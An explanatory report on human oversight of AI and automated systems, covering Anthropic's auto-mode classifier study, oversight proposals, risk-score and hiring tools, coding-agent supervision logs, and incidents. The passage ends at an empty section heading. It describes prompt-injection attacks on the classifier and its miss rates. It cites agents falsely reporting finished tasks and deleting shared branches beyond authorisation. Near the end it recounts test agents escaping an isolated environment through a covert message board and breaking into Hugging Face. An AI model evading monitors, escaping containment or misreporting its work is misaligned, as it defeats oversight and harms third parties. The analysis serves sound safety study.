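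Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

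The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). The testers stopped about 17 percent of commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

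| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so a tired person clicking through prompts added almost nothing as a backup. People stopped about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only about 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

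The study does not show that a classifier beats careful human review. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and nothing bad could happen if they approved a dangerous command. Anthropic also does not report how often people or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053.

An earlier engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. The article also calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The controlled study is better evidence that repeated approval wears people down than that nobody can approve actions well.

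Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This difference is consistent with the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

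### How the classifier deals with unexpected actions

The version described in the engineering article has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass-deleting stored data, disabling logs or sending internal data outside the company. These rules cover only foreseen dangers, but the classifier also has a broader instruction to treat anything the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorised unless the user asked for it.

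This default can catch actions that no rule describes. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the classifier can detect that the user did not authorise an action, nobody has to predict that the agent will take it.

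In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, that version missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded harmful actions that nobody had recognised as harmful, so the miss rate for those is unknown.

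Some evidence suggests that improvements to the classifier extend to new attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the newer version with artificial examples and shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the strengthened classifier on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

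In another test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack several Claude models by hiding instructions in material that the agent read. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded on average without it, so the test is weak evidence that the classifier helps.

A classifier of this sort checks only whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, so even a very good one will not catch wrong results in an agent's ordinary work. In the version described in the engineering article, edits to files inside the user's project did not go through the classifier, so it would not have stopped an agent from writing the programming experiment's faulty billing function, which ignored refunds.

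### Whether a classifier counts as human oversight

A classifier acting alone is an automated safeguard, not human oversight, because no person monitors the agent. In auto mode, people can still change the rules, and the agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In the older version, the program stopped if no user was available to ask.

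This arrangement can make better use of a person's attention by replacing a long series of routine approvals with a few cases that need a decision. But the person usually becomes involved only after the classifier flags an action, so nobody is alerted to an unexpected action that the classifier labels harmless.

A provider of a high-risk system could reasonably use a classifier to reduce risks under Article 9 of the AI Act or to help overseers monitor the system. But the classifier would be unlikely to satisfy Article 14 by itself, because that article requires oversight by people. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

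### Proposal: oversight in three layers

All the tested measures concern someone or something checking individual answers or actions. Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into at least three layers, because different risks become visible at different times and to different people:

- Real-time oversight concerns individual outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report before it affects the patient.
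- Systemic oversight concerns results across many cases. A developer notices that a model's performance is declining and retrains it.
- Compliance oversight concerns legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

The systemic layer is the most promising for catching unexpected errors that form a pattern. One example is the count by group that exposed Amsterdam's bias against women. Staff don't need to predict the direction of a bias, but they do have to choose to compare results by gender.

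Auditors can still miss rare errors. If an unexpected error affects five of 10,000 applications and auditors fully reinvestigate a random 500, the chance that their sample includes at least one of the five is about 23 percent. An office can improve its chances of finding such errors by collecting appeals and complaints in one place, because complaints from two applicants in the same merged municipality may reveal a pattern that neither caseworker would notice alone.

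People doing systemic oversight also need to look for cases that don't fit their existing categories. When Wang and colleagues began classifying failed agent runs, the reports from an initial 20 runs listed 14 points where the categories did not fit. One concerned crashes in the service that supplied the AI model. They then searched the original records and found that in 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had issued a final answer that no agent had written. None of the existing failure labels covered this. They could find it because they had complete records. An organisation that kept only a category for each failure would have lost the evidence.

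Gaube and colleagues turned the three layers into a template for documenting who monitors what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template can expose gaps in an organisation's plans. In the hiring example, it revealed that responsibility could become unclear between two formally appointed overseers. The researchers did not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

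### Proposal: anticipatory oversight of agents

Gaube and colleagues say that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. Even a single agent may act so often that approving each step would defeat the purpose of delegating to it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people exercise more of their control before the agent acts.

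One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, most of the requests it declines are from students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader would reject this pattern because she is committed to supervising her students.

Baum and colleagues want the person overseeing an AI agent to write what they call a normative agenda. It would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments it must respect, and when it must hand a decision back to the overseer. After the agent has worked for a while, the overseer inspects its record and revises the agenda. Repeated revision is central to the proposal because Baum and colleagues accept that the overseer cannot list every case in advance.

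A general commitment can cover situations that no specific rule mentions. If the agenda gives priority to supervising students, the agent has a reason to accept a student's request on a busy Tuesday, even though nobody predicted it. But the agent could misinterpret the commitment, and that may be the error the leader needs to catch.

Instructions about when to hand over have a similar limit. The agenda might require the agent to stop when it is uncertain or the situation is new, but this helps only if the agent or a monitoring program detects the uncertainty or novelty. Otherwise, the leader finds the error during her inspection, after some students have missed their meetings. Anticipatory oversight can then only prevent the error from recurring.

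Inspection must also compare the agent's account with what happened. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. A leader who reads only the agent's justifications could miss these false reports.

The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether current technology can meet its requirements. One requirement, that the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes, can be tested. A deployer could run a simulation without the priority for students and see whether the agent declines more of their requests. If nothing changes, the written priority probably has little influence on the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations that cannot meet the conditions for overseeing high-risk agents should postpone using them.

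### Proposal: redesigning the overseer's work

Gaube and colleagues also want organisations to change the conditions overseers work under. Productivity targets, for example, can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Caseworkers who are judged by the number of files they close are unlikely to investigate a vague suspicion.

Anthropic's experiment supports reducing the number of decisions people have to make. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, roughly three times the rate after 50 prompts. An organisation could remove prompts for harmless actions or rotate its reviewers, but this would not solve the problem by itself, because testers let most dangerous commands through even early in a session.

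Feedback may help more with errors that nobody has described. The programmers who learned how their first solutions had performed fixed more silent defects in later tasks, even though those defects were different. An office could insert test cases into its caseworkers' normal work and show them afterwards what they missed. This would be most useful if the test errors kept changing, because staff who always saw misread incomes might only get better at checking incomes.

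Working without the AI some of the time could also help. It would preserve the skills that Gaube and colleagues want organisations to invest in, and it would provide the blind comparisons described above. These are reasonable inferences from the evidence, but they need testing in real workplaces, where extra reviews also take time and money.

### Proposal: limits on what the system can do

Limits can reduce harm even when no overseer recognises an error. Suppose an agent issues refunds, and separate software caps its total payments at 2,000 euros a day. The agent might misread a currency, obey a fraudster or fail in a way that nobody has imagined, but it cannot exceed the cap. If staff take five days to notice the problem, the loss is at most 10,000 euros. The company can plan for that maximum loss, but it still needs to monitor the agent.

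A limit on consequences usually protects better against unexpected errors than a list of forbidden actions. The payment cap limits the loss whatever the reason for the refund, while a rule against refunding the same order twice stops only that mistake. But some harms are hard to cap by quantity. If the research leader's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, a single message can do most of the damage. For such cases, Anthropic's classifier always blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

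Organisations may not be able to let an agent act freely and undo its mistakes later. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring the agent also does not reverse its effects elsewhere, such as a payment that has already left the bank. Delaying the payment avoids this problem if someone checks the payment before it goes out.

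Designers can also limit the consequences of an output. In a welfare office, a flag from the model could lead to a brief request for one document instead of a full investigation. A wrong flag would then do the applicant less harm, whatever caused the error. Such limits do not help when the harm comes from the system's failure to act, as when a model that screens X-rays misses a tumour.

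## Records of oversight in deployed systems

An organisation that logs its overseers' work usually knows how often they accepted or rejected an output, but not how often they were right to. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the errors and so know which outputs are wrong. In a rare exception, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused child welfare hotline staff to see wrong risk scores for some families for more than two years. Researchers could later compare the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen.

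### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected neglect in Allegheny County, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home later, and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

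The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with several earlier reports could get the score of a family with none. The wrong scores looked the same as correct ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the call workers did not know about the problem, which lasted until February 2019.

After the county found the fault, it could recalculate the scores from the correct data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared reports that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. They found that workers did not simply follow the display. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent of those with a higher correct score to investigation, and around 30 percent of the others. The results of the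 investigations suggest that these decisions were right. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers also rejected some mistaken mandatory flags, even though this required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those that the tool had flagged by mistake.

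Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a second paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, accounting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. They again found that workers avoided being misled by scores that were too low. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that a worker would investigate the report were about 1.7 times the odds for a report with the same correct score and no display error.

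This result seems strange because a worker who fully corrected for the error would have treated the two reports alike. The explanation seems to be that the fault did not affect families at random. The families it affected were at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated, and the workers apparently learned of the danger from other sources. The study shows that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from workers correcting the score and how much from the cases being more serious.

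In the second paper, however, workers seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged report than a similar report without a flag, and those investigations less often led to services for the family. This is consistent with the 57 percent, because the first paper compared wrong flags with all flags, including correct ones on families at very high risk, while the second compared them with unflagged reports of similar risk. A wrong flag may therefore have led workers to investigate more often than they would have without it, but less often than they did after a correct flag. Both comparisons are uncertain because only 41 reports were wrongly flagged.

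If the pattern is real, hotline staff were better at catching missed dangers than false alarms. A plausible reason is that a worker who ignores a high score risks leaving a child in danger and has to convince a supervisor first. But people in other jobs can lean the other way. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges became more lenient when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

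### What the call workers had besides the score

Unlike many overseers in the experiments, the hotline staff had information that did not come from the model. They had spoken to the person making the report, and they could look up the family's records in the county's database, which had the correct data. They also had time, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the written report. The score appeared only after the worker had entered the details of the case.

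This is close to what Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access calls for. To counter the unexpected error, a worker only had to read that a family had a long history and give that history its usual weight. This was ordinary evidence, and using it did not require knowing that a query was returning zeros.

Apparently nobody on the hotline worked out that the tool was broken. Workers compensated for wrong scores case by case, but the fault continued, and families whose workers did not compensate remained exposed to it. Article 14 of the AI Act covers detecting and addressing anomalies, and the workers partly addressed this one without detecting it. Routinely comparing the model's live inputs with the database could have revealed the fault much sooner, because the mismatch was obvious once someone recalculated the inputs.

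De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool showed only a score, not the inputs behind it. If it had displayed "earlier reports: 0", a worker might have spotted the mistake. But workers might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, which would have left them worse off. The study cannot show which of these would have happened.

Many of the workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If automation erodes skill through lack of practice, their replacements might cope less well with wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing senior workers, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with junior workers who had started afterwards. The junior workers' decisions followed the scores more closely, but there was no evidence that they were worse at compensating for the fault.

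The comparison is mildly encouraging, but it covers only December 2016 to July 2018, when junior workers sat beside colleagues who remembered working without the tool and could pass on their habits. Workers might behave differently on a hotline where nobody has screened a call without the tool.

Staff discretion also kept the tool from widening the racial gap in investigations. If the tool had made the decisions alone and investigated the same number of reports, it would have chosen 66 percent of those involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, according to Fogliato and colleagues. With staff deciding, the figures were 62 and 53 percent, and this nine-point gap was as large as before the tool was introduced.

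Letting people override a system does not always improve decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova describe research on bail in Kentucky, where a tool recommended release without a financial bond for defendants at moderate risk. Judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. How people use the power to override depends on their own judgement as well as on the system's output.

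Allegheny County may also be atypical because it let researchers study its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults of this kind are common but that organisations rarely admit to them, and a county that does may well be better run than one that doesn't.

### Staff who follow a score and staff who dismiss it

Police in Durham often followed their tool's reoffending scores and seem to have relied on it more heavily. But frequent agreement does not prove that the officers deferred to the tool, because a careful officer and a reasonably accurate score should often agree. Testing for deference would require knowing which scores were wrong and what the officers did in those cases.

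*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which child welfare teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a new tool that scored, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would have to leave home within two years. These teams discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score.

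The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of the score. In both, the team had planned to close the report but reconsidered after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. Across the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision.

When the score matched what a team had already decided, the team noted this and moved on, and the researchers saw no one question it. When the score didn't match, the workers usually attributed the difference to the tool's weaknesses, such as relying too much on a family's history or not taking account of the circumstances. One worker guessed that a score would be 8, heard that it was 15, and kept to 8.

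Some of these criticisms were fair. The tool did not use the new report, so it could not account for a recent injury or a divorce. Others were guesses by people who had three hours of training, some of whom admitted they had not read the material. For example, some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not include criminal records.

Asking people to decide before they see the output is a sensible way to protect their judgement, and it seems to have worked here. A wrong score would rarely have changed what these teams did. But the meetings also show that disagreeing with the tool achieves little if nobody follows it up. The workers had a ready explanation for any surprising score, so they could have mistaken a fault like the one in Allegheny County for one of the tool's quirks. They could have dismissed a correct warning in the same way. We cannot tell from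 the transcripts how often that happened, because they do not record which scores were right.

Eiermann and colleagues recorded the meetings in a single county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew about the cameras. The workers' attitude to the scores may have changed since then. But they were making decisions about real families, so the transcripts are better evidence of how staff talk about a score than interviews or invented cases.

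### Recruiters who start from an AI's list

Human oversight looks more successful in the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and contact about 23 per job. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), whose first author works for Jobindex, analysed the logs for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025.

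They measured fairness by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men whom they contacted. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a lower ratio means that women had less chance. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list.

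| Candidates | Jobs | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's top choices | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – of these, found on the AI's list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – of these, found in the recruiter's own later search | 37,070 | 0.876 |

People working with the AI produced the fairest lists, ahead of people alone and well ahead of the AI alone. But recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the jobs done with and without it may have differed. The AI's top choices were slightly fairer for the jobs where recruiters used its list (0.710) than across all jobs (0.699), which hints at such a difference. The advantage over people alone was also small. The paper reports it as 0.063,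 but the two averages in the table differ by only 0.041.

The comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters used the AI's list, its top choices had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters picked from that list had a fairer ratio of 0.791.

This case is relevant to unexpected errors because the recruiters could not have been correcting a bias they saw. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from the search results, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from first names. The recruiters used different criteria from the model's, and theirs happened to favour women more. They may have wanted a more varied list, as Kaya and Bogers suggest, but the logs do not record the recruiters' reasons.

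An overseer can therefore reduce an error without recognising it, by judging independently. An organisation cannot count on this, since independent judgement could just as well add to the error. It also did not remove the bias at Jobindex, where recruiters' choices favoured men in about 85 percent of the 87 job categories analysed. In childcare, men were more likely to hear from a recruiter even though women had almost 64 percent of the CVs.

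The ratio also measures only the balance between women and men. It compares everyone with a CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the job, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

### How people supervise coding agents

A person supervising an agent has to decide repeatedly whether to step in, unlike a recruiter who looks at a list once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users made these decisions from late 2025 to early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, and users could switch this off.

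New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and a session can contain many turns, so the approval and interruption percentages are not directly comparable.

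Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to on the loop. This interpretation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that users stop paying attention altogether when they stop approving every action.

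However, there are other possible explanations for the figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have changed the default setting because they always preferred fewer prompts. People who came to distrust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

Users interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. An AI model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason and classified 32 percent as supplying missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent as cases where the user had received enough help. The logs do not show how many errors passed without an interruption, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

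Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, but they may also have become less watchful, and a rising success rate could hide that.

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own and returns control to the user. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops do not help with errors the model makes confidently, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

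Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, so involvement was lower on the work that is probably hardest for a person to check afterwards. These percentages are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, some companies may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

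Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. An overseer who steps in afterwards cannot undo these actions, though some of them may have been simulations.

Both data sets come from one company and consist largely of programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works. A lawyer or doctor who wants to check an agent's answer may have to redo much of the work. Anthropic also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which covered agents more generally and found that agents in production tended to be simple and to work under human supervision. This finding describes how organisations set up their agents but doesn't show how well the supervisors perform.

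### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but it concludes from the high rate that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is catching dangerous commands. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 10 of the commands are dangerous. A careful reviewer stops 9 of the 10 and also rejects 2 percent of the 990 safe commands, or about 20, so she approves 97.1 percent overall. Another reviewer reads nothing and rejects 30 commands at random. He approves 97 percent, almost the same share, but on average he stops only 3 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with her 90 percent.

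An approval rate can set an upper limit on the detection rate, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch. If reviewers reject 3 percent of all commands, the dangerous commands they catch can make up at most 3 percent of the total. The detection rate is therefore at most the rejection rate divided by the share of commands that are dangerous. If 10 percent of commands were dangerous, these reviewers would have caught at most 30 percent of them. If only 1 percent were dangerous, they could have caught them all. Judging reviewers by their approval rate requires knowing how common dangerous commands are.

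Anthropic supports its conclusion by pointing out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they are clearly able to say no. But a user may reject a good plan because she prefers another approach, while she has little reason to reject a safe command to list the files in a folder. Some of the difference between 3 and 39 percent must therefore come from what users are deciding on rather than how closely they look.

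The company's data on settings are more informative than the 97 percent approval rate, which covers only the permission prompts users still receive and so excludes anyone who has turned them all off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about terminal commands. Almost half have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

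People may have good reasons for these settings, such as working on a separate machine where nothing valuable can break. But the settings show that many users have given up the chance to stop a command before it runs, which an approval rate cannot show. To measure how well people use that chance, Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands in its controlled test.

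## Incidents in which a person could have intervened

Logs of routine oversight seldom show whether an overseer was right to step in or hold back. But after a serious incident, investigators often work out what the system did, what the people responsible for it could see, and how long they had to act.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was on the loop, sitting at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

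The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her earlier positions with each switch, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking at false alarms. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the software didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

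The safety driver could not see how the software was classifying Herzberg, but she did not need that information to intervene. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Unlike a caseworker who sees only a risk score, she could have looked through the windscreen to judge whether the car was responding correctly.

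The operator of the self-driving Uber SUV was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a video, and the police concluded she was watching a television show, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

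The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

About five months before the crash, Uber had made the operator's job harder by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had installed cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber also knew that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks, since it trained its operators to expect this, and it relied on them to deal with the danger.

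Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would not have depended on anyone's attention.

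In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

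The Tempe case fits this description only partly. The safety driver had a clear view and enough time to intervene, but she chose to look at her phone, so she was not just a scapegoat. However, the NTSB traced her long distraction partly to Uber's poor safety culture, and she was the only one to face criminal charges.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had much less chance to prevent them. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and was not AI. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by adjusting the tail. It used only one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down again after every correction by the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people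 in total.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know what was moving the tail. They could feel the nose going down, but the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including one for an imminent stall. A standard procedure for a runaway tail adjustment would have let them cut power to the motor with two switches, but they first had to recognise the problem amid the alarms.

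In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the results catastrophic.

After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of the procedure. The Ethiopian flight lasted about six minutes. Its crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel meant to replace the motor. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

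In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive suggested that the pilots had not fully followed the procedures. Blaming the pilots comes closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than the Tempe case does, because Boeing had withheld information the first crew needed and had overestimated how fast people react. But the blame later shifted to Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge of deceiving regulators about MCAS.

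MCAS followed fixed rules, so anyone with its specification could have worked out how it would respond to a faulty sensor. The Lion Air pilots could not predict its response because nobody had told them it existed. An output can therefore be unpredictable to the overseer even when the developer could predict it. In that situation, describing the behaviour in a manual helps. The developer of a machine-learning model may not know about the behaviour either, in which case they cannot document it.

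Two other lessons apply to AI. A provider that relies on a person to respond in time should measure how long people take under realistic conditions, including all the alarms that would sound at once. It should also test the override with the system in the state it will be in when someone needs to use it. On the Ethiopian flight, the switches worked, but the next step was physically too hard for the pilots.

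### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The pilots and the safety driver had seconds or minutes to intervene, but OpenAI's staff had weeks to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident the following month.

To test how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, OpenAI switched off some safeguards so it could measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared software service and to reach the internet through it. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents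 discussed in their messages.

The table shows when OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something unusual.

| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The report mentions no intervention |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
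| 5 July | After an outage, evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the test and, on 20 July, linked the agents to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity that played no part in the intrusion, so OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck.

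Staff could see some of what was happening but had trouble interpreting it. In a test where agents are meant to attack software, an alert about an attack can look like a sign that the test is working. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, yet according to OpenAI, its existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Sterz and colleagues' conditions of knowledge and power can therefore exist in an organisation without any one person meeting both.

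OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July by closing the weaknesses it had found, but on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a weakness nobody had known about. Halting the tests until staff understood why agents kept leaving the environment would probably have prevented the intrusion, because it would have stopped agents from using unknown weaknesses as well as known ones.

Stopping the agents also took more than one step. OpenAI halted the test soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert, but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. An organisation that relies on a stop function needs to know everywhere the system is running.

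On 27 June, the test continued because staff were unsure, and OpenAI has since changed its procedure for such cases. Its new monitoring is meant to notify people within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The new rule will interrupt some harmless research, but staff no longer have to understand an unexpected error before stopping the work.

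### The Medicare statistics portal

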